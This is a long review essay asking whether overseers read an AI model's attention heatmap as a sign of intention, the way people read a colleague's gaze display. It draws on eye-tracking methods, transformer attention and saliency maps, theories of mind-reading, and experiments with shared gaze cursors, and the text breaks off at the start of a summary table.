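# Do people read a model's attention map as intention, as they read another person's gaze?

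## Gaze displays, attention maps and what it means to read intention into them

A gaze display is an on-screen picture of where a person is looking or has looked. Designers build gaze displays mainly for people who work together at a distance, so that each can see what the other is attending to. An attention map is a picture of numbers from inside an AI model, laid over the text or image that the model received. Researchers use it to see which parts of the input the model drew on. Both are often drawn as heatmaps, in which stronger colour stands for a larger number. People commonly treat a partner's gaze as a clue to what the partner is thinking about and will do next. The question is whether people who oversee AI models read an attention map the same way, and whether they would be right to. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, so an answer has to draw on related research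 on gaze, models and how people respond to heatmaps.

Suppose two screens show the same six-page supply contract. The colour on the first marks where a colleague's eyes rested while she read it. Her manager has also asked a language model whether the company should sign, and the colour on the second screen is the model's attention map. On both screens most of the text is pale and clause 14, which lets either side end the contract on thirty days' notice, is dark red, so a visitor could not tell the screens apart without labels. The manager may well look at the first screen and think that the colleague is worried about clause 14 and means to raise it. With the second screen, the manager is an overseer, a person who watches a model's work in order to accept, correct or stop it, and may think much the same about the model.

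### From the eye to the heatmap

The data for the colleague's heatmap come from an eye tracker. In the usual desktop setup, described in *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (Kasneci, Maquiling and colleagues, 2024), infrared light shines on the eyes, cameras near the screen record its reflection from the cornea, and software works out the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil relative to those reflections. Because eyes differ, the tracker must first be calibrated. The person looks at a few points at known positions on the screen, and the software estimates how to convert measurements of that person's eyes into screen positions. The tracker then produces a stream of gaze samples, often thirty or sixty a second, each with a position and a time.

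When people read, their eyes rest on one place, jump, and rest again. The pauses are called fixations, and readers take in most of the visual detail during them. A fixation often lasts between 100 and 350 milliseconds. The jumps are called saccades. Eye-tracking software has to sort its samples of eye position into fixations and saccades, and Kasneci and colleagues explain two simple ways to do it. One sets a speed limit, for instance between 30 and 50 degrees of rotation per second, and counts slower samples as part of a fixation. The other looks for samples that stay within a small area for some minimum time. The right thresholds depend on the equipment and on what the person is looking at, so the resulting list of fixations depends on someone's judgement.

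Next, each fixation has to be matched to a word. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, made both human and model maps for the same passages. For the human maps, they took screenshots of the text, used character recognition to find a box around every word, and assigned each fixation to the nearest box. They discarded fixations too far from any word. They also corrected for drift, a common fault in which the recorded position slides onto the line above or below the one being read. Adding up the time spent on each word gives its total reading time, and in their pictures a darker shade means longer fixation.

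A gaze heatmap can also run live. D'Angelo and Gergle, in *An Eye For Design* (2018), built one for pairs of people searching a picture together from separate computers. Each fixation puts a yellow circle, 80 pixels wide, on the partner's screen. Where circles overlap, the colour deepens through orange to dark red, and old fixations fade after fourteen seconds so that they do not cover the picture. The paper also describes other gaze displays. The most common is a gaze cursor, which marks where the person is currently looking. Others draw a path of lines between successive fixations, or show a circle only when both partners look at the same place at once. A path preserves some of the order in which the eyes moved, but a heatmap of total reading time does not, so the manager cannot tell from the red on clause 14 whether the colleague stopped there at the start, at the end, or in six separate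 visits.

### From the model to the heatmap

A language model first splits the contract into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. Within a head, each token has an attention weight for every token it can take information from, and the weight sets how much it takes (a later section gives the formula). Researchers began to visualize these weights soon after transformers appeared (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

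Those early drawings showed relations between pairs of words, so they did not look like gaze. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) presents a view that lists the tokens twice, side by side, and joins them with lines whose thickness reflects the attention weight in a chosen head. A thick line might show heavy attention from "thirty" to "notice", a relation with no obvious counterpart in a record of where somebody's eyes rested.

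To make a heatmap over the contract, someone has to reduce the weights for all the pairs to one number per word. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, given 1,000 tokens, produces 1,024 tables of up to a million weights. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues averaged over the heads in a layer and added up the attention that each token receives from the others. They then left out the model's special bookkeeping tokens, rescaled the values so that each word had a share of the total, and summed the pieces of words back into whole words. This procedure is reasonable, but another designer might show a single head, or only the weights that feed into the next word of the answer, and clause 14 might then turn pale. The units also differ, since red on the colleague's gaze heatmap stands for seconds and red on the model's stands for a share of attention.

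A saliency map looks like an attention map, but it shows scores that estimate how much each part of the input affected the model's output. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, sort saliency methods into three families. Occlusion methods blank out part of the input, such as clause 14, run the model again, and measure how much its recommendation changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in each part of the input. Propagation methods start with the output score and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, to the input words. Saliency methods typically cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight comes from one point within it. Bastings and Filippova warn that, by that point, the representation at a word's position may already contain information from other words.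 Red on clause 14 in an attention map may therefore partly reflect clause 13.

Researchers do not always follow this division when they name their maps. Grad-CAM, a popular technique from image classification, uses gradients to estimate which regions of a picture counted towards a given label, so its output is a saliency map in the sense just given. *Attention IoU* (2025) calls that output an attention map. So does *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026), although it acknowledges that "saliency map" is the usual name. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, use "attention map" for pictures of human attention and for model explanations because they wanted one term for both. Kasneci and colleagues instead class heatmaps of human gaze as "saliency maps". The methods can also overlap. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision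 Transformers*, point out that people applying Grad-CAM to a transformer that processes images may build the heatmap from attention weights or from several other internal quantities, and that each choice changes what the colours mean.

Here, "attention map" means a picture of attention weights, "saliency map" means a picture of scores for how much each part of the input affects the output, and "heatmap" means only the visual form, whatever numbers it shows. Everyday phrasing still blurs the distinction. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a saliency map finds the pixels where a small change would most change the prediction, then says the network is "looking at" those pixels.

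### Four claims about clause 14

A person who sees the dark red clause can draw several conclusions from it, some much stronger than others. In research on collaboration, *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) distinguishes knowing where others are working from knowing what they are doing and what they will do next. For heatmaps, it helps to separate conclusions about location, processing, influence and purpose.

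The location claim is only that the mark is on clause 14, but on the colleague's screen the mark can still be in the wrong place. D'Angelo and Gergle calibrated their trackers to an accuracy of between half a degree and one degree of visual angle. At an ordinary viewing distance, one degree covers about a centimetre of screen, enough to move the colour by a line or two of small print. The model's screen has no comparable error, since the software records exactly which token each number belongs to. Errors there can come from the squeezing, which determines which numbers are displayed at all.

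A processing claim is the stronger claim that the source of the mark took the clause in. The colleague may have done so, or she may have rested her eyes on it while thinking about something else. She has surely also read words that carry no mark. Readers of left-to-right text pick up information from about three or four letters to the left of the point they fixate and about 14 or 15 to the right, according to research that *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) draws on. A transformer computes something for every token, so in a thin sense the model took in the whole contract, including the pale parts. It is harder to say what it extracted from the red clause. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) makes this point with a photograph of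 a bird. A map can show that the head mattered to the classification without showing whether it was the colour of the eye, its shape, or both. Similarly, clause 14 might be red because of the word "terminate", or the number thirty, or because it opens a new page.

Influence means that the clause affected what the source did. Suppose the colleague recommends against signing. She may have spent a full minute on clause 14 because it contains a double negative, decided that it was harmless, and rejected the contract over the price. Her reading time would look the same if she had rejected the contract because of the clause. To find out, the manager could ask her, or could give a similar reader a copy without the clause. This kind of test is easy to run on a model, and saliency maps are meant to show this influence, while attention maps are not, or not directly. But Barez and colleagues note that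 even when saliency methods indicate which inputs matter to a prediction, they do not necessarily show how the model uses them. Many of these maps show only the size of an effect, so the red clause could have pushed the recommendation towards signing or away from it.

The last claim is about purpose, that the source is pursuing some aim related to clause 14. The colleague may want a longer notice period or plan to copy the wording into another contract, but neither aim is visible on the screen. Belardinelli (2023), in *Gaze-based intention estimation*, describes intentions as hidden states that an observer can infer only once they show in behaviour. Following the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, Belardinelli also separates intentions by timescale, from goals that last minutes or much longer to the control of single movements in fractions of a second. So "she intends to reread that sentence"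 and "she intends to get that clause changed" are both purpose claims, though the gaze record gives much more direct evidence for the first.

A claim about purpose differs from a claim about influence mostly in that it lets us predict what will happen in other circumstances. If the colleague wants the notice period changed, she will look for it when the next draft moves it to clause 9, and she will bring it up by phone if the supplier cancels the meeting. A claim about influence supports no such predictions, because it covers only the difference this clause made to this recommendation.

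An overseer can easily overlook that gap when reading the model's heatmap. An overseer who sees the clause in red may conclude that the model means to warn the company about it, while a more suspicious one may conclude that the model means to get it past everyone unnoticed. The heatmap is consistent with both conclusions, and also with a model that has no aim concerning the clause but whose recommendation changes when the clause is present.

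Only the purpose claim counts as intention attribution, which means concluding that the source of a cue has a purpose concerning the marked place. The term applies whether or not the viewer is right, and whether or not a model can have purposes at all. The next section uses theories of how we understand other minds to discuss why people might draw this conclusion.

The later sections identify which of the four claims each study tested, which is not always the one its wording suggests. For example, someone who watches a partner's gaze and correctly guesses which clause the partner will mark up next may have worked out what the partner wants. Or they may only have noticed that people tend to click where they have just been looking, which requires no thought about the partner's aims.

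## Theories of why a marked location might look like a purpose

### What a look reveals about the next action

People's eyes mostly go where their task requires, so the manager who sees clause 14 in red has some reason to expect the colleague to raise it. In a classic experiment that Belardinelli describes, the psychologist Alfred Yarbus showed people the same picture several times with a different question each time, such as how old or how wealthy the people in it were. The path of the viewers' eyes changed reliably with the question.

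Gaze is more closely tied to purpose when people use their hands. Researchers have used head-mounted eye trackers to record people making tea or sandwiches. People looked mostly at objects the task required, usually just before they needed each one. Their eyes reached an object half a second to a second before their hands did, and sometimes moved to the next object before the hand had finished. They rarely looked at their own hands or at what they were carrying. Belardinelli concludes that gaze can predict the next step when people handle objects. The vision scientist Michael Land explains this by supposing that the brain keeps an agenda of steps and passes it to the systems that move the eyes and the hands. On this account, the eyes carry out their part first, so they give an observer who cannot see the agenda clues to the next step.

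These predictions usually do not extend far ahead. Drivers' eyes lead their hands by about one to five seconds, which Belardinelli considers too short to reveal long-term intentions. In a digital version of the board game Ticket to Ride, however, researchers used players' fixations to identify their planned routes sooner. The colleague with the contract is a harder case because no hand movement follows her gaze and the manager wants to know what she will say at a meeting next week.

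A single look can also mean many things. Amati, in *Eye gaze as a cue for recognizing intention and coordinating joint action*, points out that people look at an object because they are searching, monitoring, choosing or planning, or just because something sudden caught their eye. Computer systems that infer intentions from gaze often handle this uncertainty with Bayes' rule:

P(I | E) = P(E | I) × P(I) / P(E)

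Here, I is an intention and E is the observed eye movements. P(I) is how likely the intention was beforehand, P(E | I) is how likely someone with that intention is to move their eyes this way, and P(E) is how common such eye movements are overall. Suppose one reviewer in five intends to dispute the notice period, 80% of those reviewers dwell on clause 14, and 20% of the others do. Seeing the colleague dwell there raises the probability that she intends to dispute it from 20% to 50%. If the clause is so badly written that 60% of the other reviewers also dwell on it, the probability rises only to 25%.

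The manager has a rough sense of these figures for people, from years of reading contracts and watching others read them, but doesn't know how often a clause turns red when the model has an aim concerning it, or how often it turns red when the model has none. People may still infer an aim from the red, and psychologists and philosophers have suggested several reasons why.

### From eyes to minds

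In the 1990s the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen proposed that humans have evolved a four-part system for reading minds. An intentionality detector interprets behaviour in terms of goals and desires. An eye direction detector notices eyes, works out where they are pointing, and comes to represent this as seeing. A shared attention mechanism registers when one is attending to the same thing as another person. It also connects the two detectors, so that a child who sees her father look at a biscuit can infer that he wants it. The fourth part handles theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others see, know, want and intend.

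Tooby and Cosmides (1995), in *The language of the eyes as an evolved language of mind*, argue that people use cues such as gaze direction to "paint" intentions onto one another, much as the visual system paints colour onto objects. Intentions can't be seen, but the process is so automatic that people think they have simply observed them. If so, when the manager sees a red patch, the colleague just seems worried about clause 14, without any reasoning on the manager's part.

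It is less clear that a heatmap would trigger this process. *Schematic eye-gaze cues influence infants' object encoding dependent on their contrast polarity* explains that Baron-Cohen's eye direction detector responds to the contrast between a dark pupil and the white of the eye. Neither of the manager's screens shows any eyes. If people read a gaze display as they would read a face, they probably do so because they know the marks come from somebody's eyes. The marks on an attention map don't. The intentionality detector is a more likely route because it works from behaviour, but a finished heatmap is static.

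### Treating a thing as if it had reasons

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do, none of which requires it to have eyes. From the physical stance, we use what we know about its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers designed it to do, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

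Dennett also suggests working out an agent's beliefs by assuming that it knows whatever matters to its interests and it has had the chance to learn. A gaze display helps anyone following this rule, because it shows what the colleague has had the chance to learn. If she spent a long time on clause 14, a viewer can infer that she knows about the thirty days and will object, because she wants a secure supply. The first step of this reasoning fails for the model's heatmap, because the pale clauses were as available to the model as the red one.

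Dennett describes people's use of the intentional stance as habitual and effortless. He applies it to chess computers, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". The electrician presumably did not think that lightning had a mind. Likewise, someone might say that the model "cares about" clause 14 because this is a handy way to predict what it will do, without believing that it actually cares.

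According to Dennett, having beliefs just means being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably across many situations. So the manager's conclusion about the model could be correct, but one red patch on one contract would be poor evidence for it. The manager would have to check whether treating the model as having that aim predicts what it does with other contracts.

Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, hold that when people adopt the intentional stance, they assume a mind is producing the behaviour. They review experiments (described in a later section) in which changing only what people believed about a face changed how strongly they followed its gaze. Dennett's electrician example, however, suggests that people can talk of wants without assuming a mind. It is an open question whether they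 would do so for a heatmap.

### Looks that someone means us to notice

The looks discussed so far were by-products of what someone was doing, but people also look at things to show them to others, as when a dinner guest catches a friend's eye and then glances at the clock. On the ostensive account, eye contact signals to the friend that a message is coming, so the friend takes the glance as part of the message. Csibra, in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, proposes that even infants can recognise that someone means to communicate with them before they know what the message is, by picking up particular signals that he calls ostensive. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three: eye contact, responding in turn, and the special tone that adults use with babies.

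Much of the evidence comes from infants. In *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, Senju and Csibra (2008) showed six-month-olds videos of an actor turning towards one of two objects. The infants followed the actor's gaze after eye contact or baby talk, but not after an animation over the actor's face had drawn their attention there. According to *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, other researchers have since found the same pattern among infants in Vanuatu, so it does not depend entirely on Western parenting.

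Perhaps eye contact leads infants to follow a gaze only because it is hard to ignore. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) tested this with 22 six-month-olds in *Is ostension any more than attention?*. The infants followed the actor's gaze after eye contact, but they also followed it after the actor had shivered while looking down, which communicates nothing to them. They did not follow it when the actor had only looked down. The shivering result is fragile because it passed the usual 5% threshold on a one-sided test (p = .027) but would have narrowly missed it on a two-sided one. Csibra and Senju replied to the criticism in *For the record*, and *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, finds the evidence on this point inconsistent. If attention is enough, a vivid red patch on an attention map might have some of the same effect as eye contact.

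Adults use eye contact to decide whether a look is meant for them. Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, had people watch an animated character look at blocks and decide whether it was requesting one or only inspecting them. Participants handed over a block in 87% of trials with eye contact and 51% of trials without it. When the character made no eye contact, they handed one over in 61% of trials if it looked at the same block twice and 40% if it looked at different blocks. The effect of repetition is relevant to heatmaps, which cannot make eye contact but whose dark red can suggest that something kept returning to the same place. However, the task offered only two answers, and both implied that the character was looking at the blocks for a purpose.

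Another, simpler reason a heatmap might count as a message is that someone put it on the manager's screen. If it appears under the heading "Why the model recommends signing", the manager can reasonably assume that someone wants to point out clause 14. The display's designer is the one who wants to, but the manager may attribute that intention to the model.

### Highlighted words as an agent's reasons

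*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people make this kind of mistake with highlighted text. It draws on research that separates two ways of explaining behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to an action, while social attribution explains the action by beliefs and goals, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) stresses that social attribution concerns how people perceive behaviour, whatever its real causes.

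Jacovi and Goldberg think people attribute intentions to models, as they do to other people. They point to a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. They also give the example of a system that always translates doctors as male. A user may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

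When a system highlights words to explain its decision, Jacovi and Goldberg expect people to read the highlights as either a summary or evidence. People who read them as a summary assume that the system picked out the important parts and then based its decision on them. People who read them as evidence assume that the system decided first and then looked for words to support its decision. In both cases, people assume that the system chose the words for a reason.

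Neither reading has to be true, even of a system built to make its highlights trustworthy. In the design that Jacovi and Goldberg criticise, one component selects some words and a second makes the decision from those words alone. The selected words can still hide the real cause of the output. Researchers had regarded them as faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect that cause, because the second component never receives the other words. Suppose a reviewer praises a film about the history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is short. The first component may have learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, predict a negative verdict from that word, and pass on only "disappointed". The second component then returns the negative verdict, and the user sees a sensible highlight that leaves out "Iran".

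To see whether such hidden signals were possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. For film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. They acknowledge this does not prove that the deciding components used the positions. They propose making the decision from the full text first, then selecting words and checking that those words alone produce the same decision, so that a user who takes the highlights as evidence would be right.

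These were tests of models, not of people reading highlights, so the claim about what readers assume depends on the analogy with human behaviour. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), by contrast, holds that the marks have no meaning until someone interprets them, and that the interpretation may or may not involve intent. The analogy is also weaker for attention maps. A highlighting system has a component that selects words, whereas an attention map may show weights from a computation in which no component selected clause 14 to justify the recommendation.

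### Four predictions about the model's heatmap

These theories differ on when the manager would attribute a purpose to the model. An experimenter could test them by showing many people the same picture of the contract, with clause 14 in red, and varying what they are told the red represents. It could be a colleague's gaze, a language model's attention, the output of a simple program built to find terms harmful to the buyer, or the amount of ink on the page. The experimenter would then ask what would happen if the next draft stated the same notice period in completely different words. Viewers who think the source of the red has an aim concerning notice periods should expect it to mark the new wording too.

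The simplest theory is that people attribute intention to anything that looks like a gaze display. If so, viewers should attribute a purpose to a heatmap about as often when told that the red stands for ink as when told that it stands for gaze. They should also do so more often for a heatmap than for a table of the same numbers, and perhaps more often still if the colours move, as Heider and Simmel's shapes did.

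Alternatively, viewers may see a purpose only if they believe there is a mind behind the picture. Those who think language models have minds should then attribute purposes to the model nearly as often as to the colleague, and those who don't should rarely attribute purposes to it. If people who firmly deny that the model has a mind still expect it to pursue the notice period through a new draft, that would count against this theory. Because people who believe in machine minds may differ in other ways, a stronger test would try to change the belief in a randomly chosen half of the viewers.

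Dennett's thermostat example suggests a weaker condition, that viewers need only believe the source has a goal. If so, they should attribute a purpose to the program built to protect buyers, which hardly anyone would think has a mind, but not to the ink. Telling viewers that developers trained the language model to protect buyers should also lead them to attribute a purpose to it, without changing whether they think it has a mind. The prediction is wrong if this description has no effect, or if it affects only viewers who come to think the model has a mind.

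Finally, viewers may project their own reasons onto the red clause without attributing a mind to the model, a possibility related to Yang and colleagues' theory of how people read saliency maps. For example, a manager who once lost a supplier at short notice might see the red and think, "Thirty days is far too short." To test this, an experimenter could first tell half the viewers about a supplier who suddenly quit and the other half about a buyer trapped in a bad contract. If people project, the first group should explain the red as a warning and the second as a point in the contract's favour. But people also use their own reasons to understand one another, so this difference alone would not show that viewers attribute no mind to the model. They would also have to deny that the model has a mind and not expect it to act on those reasons when it saw the new draft.

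Different predictions could be right for different responses. In the research that Wykowska and colleagues review, some basic reactions to a humanlike robot's movements resemble reactions to a person's, while reasoning about minds depends much more on what people believe the robot to be. A red patch might therefore draw the manager's eyes to clause 14 whatever its label, even if the manager's conclusions about the model depend on the label. An experiment that recorded only where people looked would then seem to show that resemblance is enough.

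## Experiments in which partners see each other's gaze

Comparing the manager's two screens makes sense only if people read a human partner's gaze display as a sign of purpose. Researchers who build such displays often assume they do. Ma, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Feel My Focus*, describe gaze as a "fast, low-effort modality that reveals intention and joint attention". The study they cite next found that people who could see each other's gaze reported more joint attention and engagement, but this doesn't show that they knew what their partner intended. Most experiments in this field test whether pairs work better when each partner can see where the other is looking, so evidence about whether people read purpose into gaze has to come from measurements made for other reasons.

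### Searching a picture together

*Coordinating cognition* (Brennan, Chen and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known result. Pairs at separate screens looked for a letter O among many Qs, while a ring on each screen marked where the partner was looking. Pairs who shared only their gaze searched about twice as fast as people working alone. They were also faster than pairs who shared their gaze and could talk, because talking took time.

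The ring let partners divide up the display without discussing it. If my partner's ring is moving through the top left corner, I should look somewhere else. To decide this, I need to know where she is looking and trust that she is taking in the letters there. I don't need to work out what she wants, because we both knew from the start that she wanted to find the O.

Neider, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinating spatial referencing using shared gaze*, used a more demanding task in which two people had to find a sniper in the windows of a simulated city and agree on the location. They communicated by speech, a gaze cursor or both. The gaze cursor again helped pairs find the target faster. Because one partner now had to show the other a place, a look could serve as a message, but the message was still about a location.

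D'Angelo and Gergle compared gaze displays in a task that separates searching for an object from showing it to a partner. Forty-eight pairs looked for objects hidden in pictures. For half of the objects, both partners had to find the same one before they could go on, so whoever found it first had to help the other. Each pair worked with all three displays, which were the heatmap described in an earlier section, a gaze path, and a circle marking shared looks, and also worked without a display.

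The path and the circle both made it quicker to show a partner the object. The paper gives times as logarithms, and the length of the sessions implies base 10. If so, the second person typically needed about 7 seconds to find the object with the path and about 12 seconds with no display. But the whole search took around 50 seconds, and neither the path nor the circle reliably shortened it. When partners were looking for different objects, none of the displays measurably changed their speed.

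The heatmap did worst. Pairs took about 56 seconds to find an object with it, compared with an average of 51 across all conditions, and they rated it less useful than the path or the circle. Part of the problem was that the colour covered what they were trying to see. One participant complained, "Oh, it's just a big red blob," and asked the partner to describe the place instead. A heatmap made after the reading is finished, like the manager's, need not have this problem, since nobody is trying to follow it in real time.

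### Pointing at things that are hard to describe

A gaze cursor should be most useful when things are hard to describe. *Gazed and Confused* (D'Angelo and Gergle, 2016) tested this with 18 pairs who assembled puzzles from either simple shapes or intricate patterns. Partners could move pieces only by selecting them at the same moment. Each pair worked side by side, then at separate screens with and without a gaze cursor, in varying order.

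The results do not show that shared gaze made pairs more accurate with the intricate pieces, although the abstract reports that it did. With those pieces, pairs scored higher side by side than at separate screens without gaze. Scores with the gaze cursor fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. The cursor did not save time either. Pairs needed 232 seconds on average with it and 223 without it, a difference well within chance, while pairs sitting together needed only 176. Pairs sitting together could also see each other's mouse cursors, so their faster times can't be attributed to gaze alone.

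The gaze cursor did change how people talked. With it, they used about a third more phrases such as "that piece" or "this one" (23 against 17) and about a quarter more acknowledgements such as "okay". In one exchange, a participant looked at two pieces in turn while mentioning them, and the partner picked out the right pair without any description. So the partner did treat some looks as pointing, but the speaker's words prompted this, because saying "this one" signals that the look is meant to communicate something.

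Without such help, the cursor could mislead partners. When the tracker was slightly off, a participant would describe one piece while appearing to look at another, and one pair settled on different pieces without noticing. Seven of the 18 pairs needed recalibration partway through. Even an accurate cursor could be unreadable. When one participant tried to point out a striped piece by looking at it, the partner answered, "Your eyes are very... You're moving a lot."

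### A gaze cursor against a mouse cursor

Most of these studies compare a gaze display with none, so it is unclear whether gaze helps because it reveals someone's attention or because any pointer helps. Müller's (2012) doctoral thesis on eye movements in remote cooperation, *Blickbewegungen in der computermediierten Kooperation*, separates the two explanations by also testing a mouse pointer.

In one experiment, 48 pairs, each with an expert and a novice, worked on a scrambled picture of 20 pieces that both partners could see. On the expert's screen, each piece was labelled with its correct position, but only the novice could move the pieces. The expert gave instructions by gaze alone, by gaze and speech, by mouse and speech, and by speech alone. On the novice's screen, the same eye-shaped cursor marked the position of the expert's gaze or mouse.

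Pairs took 119 seconds per puzzle when they could only talk and at most 76 seconds when they had a gaze or mouse cursor. Speed did not differ reliably between gaze and mouse, so seeing what the expert was attending to gave no clear advantage over seeing what the expert meant to point at. Gaze alone led to more errors than mouse and speech.

The novices' hesitation is more revealing. Müller measured how long novices took to click or release at a place after the cursor arrived there. This averaged 1.3 seconds with the mouse, 1.7 with gaze alone and 2.2 with gaze and speech. With the gaze cursor, novices were also quicker to pick a piece up than to put it down, whereas with the mouse they did both equally fast.

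Müller explains this by how hard each mistake is to correct. A novice who picks up the wrong piece can simply let go of it, but someone must undo a wrong placement. A novice who isn't sure whether a look is an instruction can therefore risk a guess when picking up a piece, but will want more evidence before putting it down. Mouse movements are less ambiguous, because the expert has little reason to move the mouse except to point.

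Other differences between the mouse and gaze cursors could explain the result. Participants had used a mouse for years but had never used a gaze cursor, and many novices complained that the gaze cursor flickered. Experts could see their own mouse cursor but not their own gaze cursor. On the question of experience, Müller notes that practice helped about equally in all conditions. Picking up and putting down also take almost the same hand movements, so general clumsiness with the gaze cursor should have slowed both.

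The cursor's flicker is harder to rule out as an explanation for the delay. Novices might have waited for a jumpy cursor to settle, and waited longer when a mistake would matter more, because they were unsure of the location rather than of what the expert wanted. But the novices' comments support Müller's explanation. They said they were confused mainly by hasty or searching looks, made while the expert was still unsure, and some valued speech because it helped them tell searching from pointing.

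The conversations fit this too. With the mouse, experts mostly needed only phrases like "that one there". With gaze, they gave exact descriptions about as often as vague ones, and the pairs exchanged more confirmations. 42 of the 48 experts preferred one of the two gaze conditions. Among the novices, who had to interpret the cursor, 24 preferred one of the gaze conditions and 22 preferred the mouse. An overseer looking at a heatmap is in the novice's position, so the experts' preference for gaze is weak evidence of how easy gaze is to read.

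### When the viewer cannot see what the partner sees

Moving puzzle pieces depends heavily on deliberate pointing, which suits a mouse. Gaze might work better in a task where it helps to know how a partner is searching. *Following closely?*, by Mueller, Helmert and colleagues, describes an experiment with such a task, which also appears in Müller's thesis. In each of 24 pairs, a searcher had to choose among six coloured paths by counting shapes and adding up numbers, but could see only a sixteenth of the screen at a time. An assistant moved this window, guided by speech and by a cursor that showed either the searcher's gaze or mouse. The assistant saw either the paths and the objects' positions or just a grey grid.

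When the assistants could see the objects, gaze and mouse worked about equally well. On the grey grid, pairs were much slower with gaze than with the mouse. Averaged over both views, they took 102 seconds with gaze and 78 with the mouse.

Mueller and colleagues also measured how closely the window followed the cursor. They calculated how often the two were in the same place at various delays, and how much this share rose at the best delay. With the mouse, the rise was 6 percentage points when the assistant saw the objects and 16 points on the grid, which suggests that assistants followed the mouse closely when they could see nothing else. With gaze, the rise was about 8 points in both cases. Several searchers told their assistants not to think and just follow the mouse. That is reasonable advice when every movement is deliberate, but eye movements are too fast and varied to follow blindly,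 so an assistant has to interpret them, and knowing what the searcher is looking at helps.

*Limitations of gaze transfer* (2014), the journal article on this design, concludes in its subtitle that without visual context, eye movements do not help to coordinate joint action. It reports that pairs with a gaze cursor and no visible objects relied more on speech. The results show that gaze was worse than a mouse. They don't show whether pairs did better with a gaze cursor than with speech alone, because every pair in the experiment had some cursor. Müller's thesis adds that some assistants on the grid ignored the gaze cursor completely, which suggests that it did not help them.

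The manager can at least see the contract under the colours on both screens. But the manager has not been advised to "just follow", since nobody has said that every red patch is there for a reason.

### Why a gaze that is always on is hard to read

A person can put a mouse aside until they want to point, but open eyes always have to rest somewhere. A gaze cursor therefore shows every look, whether the person is pointing, searching, checking or daydreaming. By the Bayes' rule reasoning in the previous section, a look that could mean any of these is only weak evidence of purpose. Face to face, we have other clues that a gaze cursor doesn't show, such as a raised eyebrow or a glance back at us to see whether we have noticed.

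People who know that a partner can see their gaze try to make it easier to read. In Müller's puzzles, 33% of the experts' fixations lasted longer than half a second when they could communicate only by gaze, compared with 16% when they could only talk. They also looked at fewer pieces, as if to avoid confusing the novice. When they could speak as well, they adapted their gaze less and explained more. People can control their gaze only to a limited extent, because they need their eyes for the task and perform worse if they hold them still for a partner.

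Gaze cursors are useful partly because senders use them to point, which complicates the comparison with the colleague's reading. D'Angelo and Gergle found that the cursor in their puzzle study helped mainly when people stared at something on purpose. If the colleague read the contract without an audience in mind, her heatmap contains no such stares, and the manager sees only the kind of looking that novices and assistants found hard to interpret.

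Showing people their own gaze cursor can make them chase it around the screen. Designers have instead tried to show less. In D'Angelo and Gergle's search study, participants found the path and the heatmap, which were always on, more distracting than the circle, but rated the circle about as useful as the path. In *Look together*, Zhang, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2017) had eight pairs stand in front of one large screen and search for an oval among 364 circles, with four kinds of gaze display. People preferred the subtler displays, but these were also easier to miss.

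Another solution is to wait before acting on a look. The system that Ma and colleagues built makes a three-dimensional copy of whatever object its wearer looks at and sends it to a remote partner. To filter out incidental glances, it ignores the first quarter of a second, then shows a small circle as a warning and starts recording only if the wearer keeps looking for another three quarters of a second. When 35 visitors tried the system at a public exhibition, they still occasionally triggered it by looking for that full second at things they didn't want to copy.

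### Do people reliably attribute intention to a partner's gaze?

"Reliably" could mean that viewers nearly always think a partner has some purpose concerning the marked place, or that they usually get the purpose right. To test the first meaning, an experimenter would have to ask viewers what they think the partner wants and allow "nothing" as an answer. To test the second, the experimenter would also need to know what the partner actually wanted. None of the collaborative experiments described here took both steps.

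The nearest thing to a direct test had no partner in it. In 2016 Deepak Akkil and Poika Isokoski published *Gaze Augmentation in Egocentric Video Improves Awareness of Intention*, in which people watched video from a driver's point of view and predicted which way the car would go at a four-way intersection. Viewers who saw the driver's gaze marked on the video predicted the direction more accurately, and felt more confident, than viewers of the same video without the marker. The driver's direction was a real intention with a known answer, so this is good evidence that a gaze display can help people predict what someone is about to do. But a viewer could do well just by knowing that drivers look where they are going to turn. And because the task asked everyone for a direction, it couldn't show whether people would think about the driver's intentions unprompted. (The next section takes up other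 experiments in which people guess plans from gaze.)

The measures in each study show how little of this research bears on purpose.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Closest measure to purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues, letter search | Search speed | None |
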